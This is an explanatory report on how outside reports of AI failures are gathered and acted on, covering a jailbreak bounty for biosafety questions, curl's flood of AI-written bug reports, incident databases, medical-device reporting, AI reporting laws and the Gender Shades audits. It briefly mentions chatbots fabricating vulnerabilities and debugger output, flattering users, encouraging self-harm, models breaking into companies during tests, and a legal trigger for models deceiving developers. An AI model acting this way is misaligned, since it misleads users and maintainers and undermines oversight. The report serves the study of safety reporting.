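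OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for certain kinds of jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions on biological safety. Applications were open from 23 April to 22 June. OpenAI vetted the participants and required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all findings confidential.

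Secrecy makes sense when a finding could help an attacker, although other developers with the same weakness can't learn from it unless OpenAI tells them. The campaign also rewards specialist knowledge, as a bounty for medical errors might. But OpenAI chose the testers and the questions, so the campaign is closer to internal evaluation than to outside discovery.

### The cost of triage at curl

curl isn't an AI system, but Stenberg has written openly about what it costs to read outside reports. The program is in very wide use, with up to 30 billion installations by Stenberg's estimate. In September 2025 a team of seven handled its security reports, which had recently been arriving at a rate of three or four a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Somebody usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report then took anywhere from hours to several days,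 and usually involved more than one person.

In the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026, only one in 20 or 30 did, so the team had to read many more reports to find each real flaw.

Many of the false reports came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and sent in whatever it wrote. One convincing report from May 2025 blamed a function that did not exist in curl and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg admitted he had spent far too much time on it.

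The bounty made such reports worth sending. With a minimum reward of $500 and a one in 25 chance of success, a report was worth at least $20 on average to someone who might have spent a few minutes on it. A careless reporter's odds would have been worse than average, but sending one took almost no effort.

Stenberg first tried other remedies. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. The team also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 20 December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne in one week and confirmed none of them. It did receive some good reports by other routes.

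The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Its maintainers wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports.

The false reports stopped, but the workload grew. In the blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. The confirmation rate was back at 15–16%. Many of the remaining reports described real bugs that posed no security risk. Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026 described a typical week in which the team received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability.

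A simplified example shows why a better confirmation rate did not bring relief. Suppose the project once received 100 reports a year, each report takes four hours to assess, and the volume then doubles twice:

| | Reports a year | Confirmation rate | Real flaws | Hours of triage | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the false reports | 100 | 16% | 16 | 400 | 25 |
| At the low point | 200 | 5% | 10 | 800 | 80 |
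| April 2026 pace | 400 | 16% | 64 | 1,600 | 25 |

Each real flaw takes no more time to find than it did at the start, but the team needs four times as many hours in total. The example probably understates the increase, because better reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obvious fake, but has to decide whether anyone could exploit a real bug described in a detailed report.

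The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, or about $36 per finding, before anyone fixed anything.

### Whether ending payment improved the reports

Ending payment may not fully explain why curl got better reports, because the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. It moved back on 1 March because GitHub lacked features it needed. In *curl security moves again* (2026), a post from late February, Stenberg wrote that the flood of reports had largely stopped, but wondered whether some reporters had not found the new address.

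AI tools were also improving quickly. By April, nearly every report showed signs of AI use, and most were of high quality. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which was once a difficult part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two". A reporter who uses such a tool is less likely to report an imaginary flaw, with or without a reward.

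Evidence from other projects suggests that better tools were the main cause. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved the reports those projects received. Bounties also weren't the only reason for the earlier junk. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that security reports to a project that had never offered a bounty had risen by 600%.

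This doesn't show that payment had no effect. Stenberg's poll was informal, and curl might have received even more reports, or worse ones, if it had kept its bounty. A large company could separate the causes by paying for reports on some products but not on similar ones during the same months, when everyone had access to the same tools.

Ending payments did not keep people away for long. In October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. A year earlier, it had received three or four a week.

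The team responded by making most of the work public. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and it handles only the more serious ones in private. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that more than 90% of reports over the previous few years were below high severity. The team hopes more people will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Attackers can also read the reports, which Stenberg called unfortunate but unavoidable. The team also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, because AI-written reports can run to hundreds of lines.

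A company with a powerful model can now send dozens of reports at once. At curl's request, a scanning service run by Anthropic scanned the project's code, and on 5 November it sent a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 rated low and one medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. At four hours each, the 45 claims alone would take one person more than a month of full-time work. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reasoned that other people with AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. Receiving the reports in one batch spares the team some duplicates.

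### Google's pause

Larger organisations have the same problem. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. The bounty, launched in August 2022, offered rewards of $100 to $31,337. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had already warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

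The pause is partial. Google is still processing reports it had already received, and it still accepts reports about the software supply chain, such as ways to tamper with the systems that build and distribute a program. Its separate bounty for AI products is also still open. Google plans to redesign the open-source programme and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, so the pause will probably last at least until then.

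Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote three weeks later that false reports had practically disappeared since spring. They may differ because Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which would support the maintainers' view that money attracts junk reports. But Google and Stenberg may also mean different things by a bad report. Curl confirmed 15–16% of its reports as vulnerabilities. A company could call the remaining 84% or so "the vast majority" even if many of them described real bugs.

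An AI company that paid for reports of wrong answers would also have to pay to check them. A curl maintainer can test a bug report by running the reporter's demonstration, but a company needs a pharmacist or a doctor to confirm that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. Doctors may also disagree about less clear-cut advice, as they did over the asthma cases put to ChatGPT Health. Confirming that a chatbot invented a court decision would cost much less.

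Companies could also make bad reports costly to send. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one that turns out to be real. Reporters would make money only if more than half of their reports were correct. At curl's April rate of about 16%, they would lose $6.80 per report on average. The same fee would do little to deter bad reports if the minimum reward were $500, because someone who was right only 3% of the time would still profit on average. A fee would also discourage people like the pharmacist, who want no reward and are unlikely to pay to point out someone else's mistake.

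## Incident databases and legally required reports

Bug bounty reports usually stay between the sender and the company, at least until the problem is fixed. Incident databases make failures public, mostly by collecting news stories. Some laws require companies to tell a regulator when a product may have hurt someone. Makers of medical devices have had to do this for decades, but the first reporting laws written for AI are only now taking effect.

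### How the AI Incident Database makes a record

According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with aviation in mind, where incident reports helped make the industry much safer. A record begins when someone submits a public report of a failure, usually a news article. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Some of the paper's authors help run the database. Because the harm only has to be alleged, editors don't need to prove what caused it. Near harm includes events such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where circumstances happened to prevent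 an accident.

Editors file a risk that has not yet harmed anyone as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after submissions that didn't meet the definition of an incident had built up in the review queue. An issue is much the same as a "hazard", and the editors plan to align their term with it.

Each new event in the AI Incident Database gets a number, and editors attach later reports of the same event to that number. The Med-Gemini entry has one report, while an entry about software that wrote violent captions for every image has 26. The number of reports mostly reflects how much journalists wrote about an event. McGregor noted in the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that more damaging and more sensational incidents tend to attract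 more reports.

Deciding what counts as one incident can be difficult. A single database entry covers multiple crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, because news reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

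When a known failure happens again, readers can add it as a *variant*, a case with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Editors list variants under the original incident. Unlike other entries, a variant doesn't need to have been published elsewhere first. A doctor who saw Med-Gemini write "basilar ganglia" again could therefore record it without finding a journalist, although Moore could not have recorded the first case this way.

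Classifying incidents is a separate step from recording them, and it lags behind. One set of labels, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the kind of harm. Another describes the technical cause and lets people mark it as known or only likely. By 2024, people had applied the first set to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the second to 188.

Software now does some of this work, with mixed results. The site's text-matching tool lists three incidents as similar to the Med-Gemini one: the violent captions, a predictive policing system and the Tesla crashes. None of them involves medicine or an invented term.

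### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two other public collections that cover much of the same ground. The OECD's monitor is the only one of the three that relies on software rather than editors.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | News and other public reports | News and trade media | News outlets worldwide |
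| How entries get in | People submit them and editors review them | People submit them and editors review them | Software collects and classifies them |
| What it includes | Harms and near harms, with issues listed separately | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and hazards |
| Open to public submissions | Yes | Yes | No, as of January 2025 |

The AI Incident Database had 759 incidents in September 2024, up from just over 300 two years earlier, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and McGregor, Paeth and Lam. The Med-Gemini entry, which an editor created no earlier than August 2025, is number 1164. AIAAIC also had hundreds of incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. By 2026, news-based databases together held thousands, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*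 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). But incident counts are a poor way to compare databases, because an editor may group 20 crashes in one entry while software may create several entries from coverage of a single event.

All three collections depend on the news, so they miss incidents that it doesn't cover. Mengesha and colleagues write that such databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and underrepresent harms that are slow or widely spread. Entries in all three may rest on the same article, so an incident that appears in all of them is not necessarily better established than one that appears in only one. A flaw that a clinician reports privately and the developer quietly fixes will probably appear in none of them.

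### Why a rising count may not mean more harm

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents mixes together three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of the harm anyone records. As a formula:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a database records 10 incidents involving a product in one year and 20 in the next. With invented figures, any of these explanations would fit:

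| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second year, more use | 2 million | 100 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, more press attention | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, more dangerous product | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, safer product with far more use | 4 million | 50 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

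The count doubled both when the product became twice as dangerous and when it became twice as safe. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to divide the number of incidents by the number of uses, the *denominator*. In the last row, 20 recorded incidents in 4 million uses is 5 per million, half the first year's 10 per million. Both rates are a tenth of the true ones, but the trend is right because the share of incidents recorded did not change.

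A denominator doesn't correct for press attention. In the third row, the rate appears to double from 10 to 20 per million, although the product is as safe as before. Comparing trends works only if reporting habits stay about the same, which is doubtful for a subject that journalists have covered more every year.

Mengesha and colleagues sort problems into four groups by their trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. A problem is "escalating", for example, if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not. They recommend giving no answer when plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

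The researchers tried the method on American conversations in which people seek support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages the act or fails to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The model estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases of harm and that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

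That jump is weak evidence about how chatbots changed. Only six of the twelve entries described individual people. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were broad accounts based on sources such as a warning from the American Psychological Association and an OpenAI statement about its users. Most of the estimate probably comes from the three broad accounts. The count therefore depends partly on which companies publish statistics about their own users, since one such statistic can raise it thousands of times over.

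Report counts can rise while use of a device falls. *Increasing adverse event reports coincide with declining Medicare billings for interspinous devices* compared reports about a type of spinal implant from 2017 to 2022 with the number of operations billed to Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Reports rose as billings fell. Growing demand can't explain this, but the implants may not have become more dangerous either. Doctors may have reported a larger share of problems, or implants from earlier years may have begun to fail. If older implants were failing, reports should be compared with the number of people living with an implant rather than the number of new operations.

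The usage figures needed to calculate incident rates are especially scarce for AI. Developers know how many conversations their chatbots have, but rarely publish figures for a particular use, such as medical advice. Charlotin's database of invented citations also lacks such figures.

### How consistently people classify incidents, and who uses the records

Even a good denominator won't help if people put the same event in different categories. There is little evidence on how consistently people categorise incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposed labels for AI security incidents, and three of its authors independently labelled five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the *Jaccard index*, the number of labels the coders share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one person picks labels A, B and C and another picks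 B, C and D, they share two of four labels and score 0.5.

Agreement between the human coders averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with them was lower, at about 0.55. Five incidents are too few to establish much, and the coders had designed the labels themselves, so other people would probably agree less. ChatGPT's lower score is a reason for caution about machine-classified records like the Med-Gemini entry, although newer models may do better.

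The AI Incident Database was meant mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who could look up past failures to avoid repeating them. McGregor also hoped that researchers would use it to study failures across many cases, and that employees would link to entries to convince colleagues that a risk needed attention.

Researchers use incident data. Piao and colleagues, for example, linked 320 incidents to 47 AI companies to compare what went wrong with what the companies' disclosure policies covered. There is much less evidence that product teams consult the records or change anything as a result. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people at government institutes, companies, universities and non-profits, who wanted to know which harms were growing and which applied to their own work. The interviews show demand for analysis that the databases don't yet provide, but they don't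 show how often anyone consults the databases.

### Compulsory reports about medical devices

Public databases depend on somebody noticing a failure and choosing to write about it. Medical device law tries to remove the choice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* and Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe who has to report what:

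| Who | To the FDA | To the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again | |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| Hospitals and other facilities | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Health professionals, patients and others | Voluntary | Voluntary |

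Device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A report does not count as an admission that the device or the company was at fault, which removes one reason not to file.

Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Even if the hospital pharmacist's chatbot were a medical device, which is doubtful for software that drafts leaflets, the hospital would not have to report the erroneous daily dose of methotrexate, because it hurt nobody. The manufacturer might have to report the error, but only if the pharmacist or someone else had told it.

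Manufacturers submit almost all MAUDE reports. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) gives their share as 96.5%, compared with 2.2% for distributors, about 0.7% for voluntary reporters and about 0.5% for healthcare facilities. These figures come from an earlier study of MAUDE data from 1991 to 2022, but the Israeli paper gives the period as 2005 to 2022 when citing another figure from that study, so the exact years are uncertain. *Reporter's Occupation and Source of Adverse Device Event Reports*, an analysis of 7.8 million records from 1997 to 2018, found nearly the same share for manufacturers, 96.6%. It also found that patients and their families reported directly to the FDA almost five times as often as physicians did.

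These shares are based on who filed each report, not who noticed the problem. A doctor or patient often tells the manufacturer, which then has to tell the FDA. Outsiders therefore find much more than 1% of the problems reported in this system, but most of their findings reach the FDA in the manufacturer's words.

Who files a report may affect its content. *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources* found that from 2005 to 2022, facilities indicated a problem with the product in 56.7% of their reports and manufacturers in 29.2%. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming something else, but the gap doesn't prove that they play problems down, because facilities also report different devices and more serious events.

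Medical device manufacturers often report adverse events late. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a study of about 4.4 million manufacturer reports, 71% of which met the 30-day limit. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers took an average of 80 days to report a death, compared with 46 for facilities. The average can exceed 30 days even if most reports are on time, because a minority of very late reports can raise it.

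Some reports also cover many events at once. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that the agency had continued the practice through undisclosed exemptions. Of the summary reports, 11% were listed as covering a single event but covered more, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In 38%, the company had entered "insufficient information" as the device problem.

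The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate event rates or compare devices, because it doesn't know how many events go unreported or how often people use each device. In 2026 it began moving its reporting databases into a single system and planned to add MAUDE by the end of May (FDA). Reports should appear sooner and be easier to find in the new system, but it doesn't supply either missing number.

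### AI devices in MAUDE

Babic and colleagues looked for reports about 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared because they were similar enough to devices already on sale. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of these (63%), one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and one that measures blood sugar. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with their table, in which the four largest product categories add up to 82%.

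A product may have many reports because its maker is more careful about reporting or because more people use it, rather than because it is worse than the others. A system that lets clinicians monitor heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports often lacked basic information. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 21.9% for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. Location matters a lot for AI because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, as Epic's sepsis model did. Without the location, nobody can use the reports to find where a model is failing.

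MAUDE's division of events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths caused further problems. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the blood sugar monitor, but their relatives had either said the device was not to blame or given no sign that it was. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the report counted as an injury linked to the device, but the company's investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

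An AI model can also be wrong without malfunctioning. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't a malfunction, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients with that score have the disease, the scores are clearly wrong. No individual report could show this. Epic's first sepsis model failed in this way, and showing it took data on thousands of hospital stays.

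Reporters have trouble finding suitable labels for other devices too. Between April and August 2026, they chose "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times and "Computer Software Problem" 11,850 times (FDA).

Useless products may generate no reports at all. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who ignore an AI tool because they find it unhelpful. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months on how their AI devices perform and on any important changes in the training data or the setting where the devices are used. These updates would be much better than reports on single patients for detecting gradual failures, but manufacturers would be measuring their own products.

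Reports about AI are hard to count. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but researchers have to match it to MAUDE themselves, and the count depends on how they do it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports linked to 36 devices, about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues found.

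### Clinical evidence and recalls

When a device has a serious problem, the company may recall it, which can mean correcting it in place or taking it off the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

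Recalls were rarer among devices whose makers had tested them in a clinical setting:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but the lack of a study may not explain most of the difference. Devices that combined software with hardware, which have more parts that can break, had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlap almost completely.

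The results are therefore consistent with clinical testing preventing recalls, but they don't establish that it does. A recall is also an imperfect sign of a bad product, since a careful company may recall a device that a careless one would leave in use.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so someone who watched only these public records would have had no warning of about half the recalls. Companies may have found some of those problems themselves, and the researchers may have missed reports that used a different product name. News of a recall can also prompt people to report problems with the device, so some reports may have followed recalls rather than led to them.

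### Reporting duties written for AI

Most AI systems aren't medical devices, so MAUDE doesn't cover them. Three recent laws create reporting duties specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in running power grids. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful general models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
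|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm; stolen or altered models, or loss of control, causing death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
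| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Role of outsiders | Anyone can complain to the authority about a breach of the Act | Members of the public can report incidents | The duty to report falls on developers |
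| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, though the high-risk rules may start later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force and the RAISE Act is not. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other laws already regulate. If that delay has taken effect, Article 73 may apply to almost no systems yet.

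Since August 2025, a separate part of the AI Act, Article 55, has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", such as the largest chatbot models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A death linked to a chatbot could fall under this article, even if the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device laws already deal with deaths and injuries. A report about a diagnostic model that missed a cancer would therefore go through the older system, where AI errors are hard to fit into categories designed for hardware.

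Mengesha and colleagues criticise all three laws as too narrow. They argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and note that reports go to different authorities and nobody is required to combine them. The American laws cover only a handful of companies. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

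The high thresholds help the authorities avoid curl's triage problem, which would be far larger if developers had to report every wrong answer from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But a law can cover some near misses without covering everything. The American device rules, for example, require manufacturers to report a malfunction that would probably kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. SB 53 has no equivalent for most accidents. The models that broke into real companies during Irregular's tests caused no reported death or injury, so the developers probably had no duty to report those break-ins as a loss of control.

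Outsiders can affect when a company must report under these laws, even when they have no formal role. Article 73's deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of a serious incident, and SB 53's from the day the developer discovers one. A doctor who tells a company that its product has seriously harmed a patient may therefore start the reporting period, provided the message reaches someone who recognises that it describes a serious incident.

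## Whether a report leads to a repair

A company can confirm a report, record it and even notify a regulator without changing its product. Suppose the developer of the hospital chatbot reproduces the error the pharmacist reported, and finds that the model turns a weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one in 30% of attempts. The developer then has to choose a repair, and the quickest repairs are usually the narrowest.

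### What a developer can do

| Repair | What it could mean here | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Train it further on correct dosing schedules | Training, then re-testing everything else the model does | The model gets worse at something nobody re-tests |
| Change the instructions | Tell the model to copy the schedule exactly as the user gave it | Little, apart from testing | The model sometimes ignores the instruction |
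| Add a filter | Block any leaflet that contains both "methotrexate" and "daily" | Some engineering, and delays for users | It misses "every morning" and blocks "do not take this daily" |
| Restrict the use | Refuse to write dosing instructions | Hospitals lose a useful feature | Staff reword the request or use another chatbot |
| Correct the documentation | Warn hospitals about weekly doses | Very little | Staff don't read the warning, and the error continues |
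| Withdraw the product | Switch off the leaflet tool | Lost income and disruption | Staff return to an older tool with its own faults |
| Do nothing | Leave the model as it is | Nothing at first | A patient takes the daily dose |

Companies often combine these repairs. OpenAI, for example, edited ChatGPT's hidden instructions before it withdrew the flattering update. A repair also has to reach the people who need it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after Epic released the second.

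Retraining is the only repair in the table that changes what the model has learned, but its side effects are hard to predict. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) retrained DeepFace, a free program that guesses from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. They used only 16 photos, one of a man and one of a woman from each of eight cricketing countries, and tested the program on 480 others.

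Before the retraining, DeepFace recognised every man. It recognised 70% of the women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but only 30% of those from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Afterwards it recognised all the women in the first group and 89% in the second, but its accuracy for men fell to 86% in the first group and 91% in the second. Total errors fell from 80 to about 45, while errors about men rose from none to about 36. A company that re-tested only women would have missed the drop in accuracy for men.

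### Fixing the example or fixing the error

A developer can make the reported error disappear without fixing its cause. If it adds a filter for methotrexate, the pharmacist's prompt will produce a correct leaflet, but the model may still get other drugs taken weekly wrong. Repeating the original prompt can't reveal this, so a good re-test also uses new prompts that could trigger the same kind of error.

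With invented figures, the number of wrong leaflets in 100 attempts might look like this:

| Test | Before | After a methotrexate filter | After successful retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The pharmacist's original prompt | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| New prompts about methotrexate | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Prompts about other weekly drugs | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| Prompts about daily drugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two repairs look equally good in the first row, but the third row shows that the filter fixed only the reported drug. The last row checks for overcorrection, because a model that wrote "once a week" on every leaflet would pass the other three tests.

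The developer also has to repeat each prompt, because an error that occurs 30% of the time has a 49% chance of not appearing in two attempts.

The examples must also be new to the developer. If the developer has trained the model on the test questions, a good score may reflect only memorized answers.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best before-and-after evidence on outside reports comes from tests of software that classifies faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female and that other companies could build into their own software.

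Existing sets of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

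| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product got about one in five darker-skinned women wrong, but a customer who saw only the last column might have thought it good enough for anyone. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

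Poorer photos from the African parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's classifier made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women.

The audit followed a form of coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that named no company. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

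### The follow-up

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits. They also tested Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered.

| | In the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
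| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit improved most for darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates. Microsoft misclassified about 56 of these women in 2017 and about four in 2018. The companies' error rates for men also fell, by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, whereas the retrained DeepFace became less accurate for men.

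In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors reported 17%. IBM counted only the answers its software was more than 99% confident in, while the auditors counted every answer. In 2017 the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so IBM's rule probably excluded many of the photos the software was most likely to get wrong. A developer that announces a repair should also publish the share of cases it left out of the test.

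### Whether public naming caused the change

The timing and pattern of the improvements suggest that the audit contributed to them. Three competitors fixed the same weakness within about six months, and two of them, IBM and Microsoft, mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the other three a year earlier.

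But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their progress is unknown. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% that year, the company would have improved as much as IBM without anyone naming it. The researchers also picked the first three companies partly for their market position, not at random, and large companies may have been planning updates anyway.

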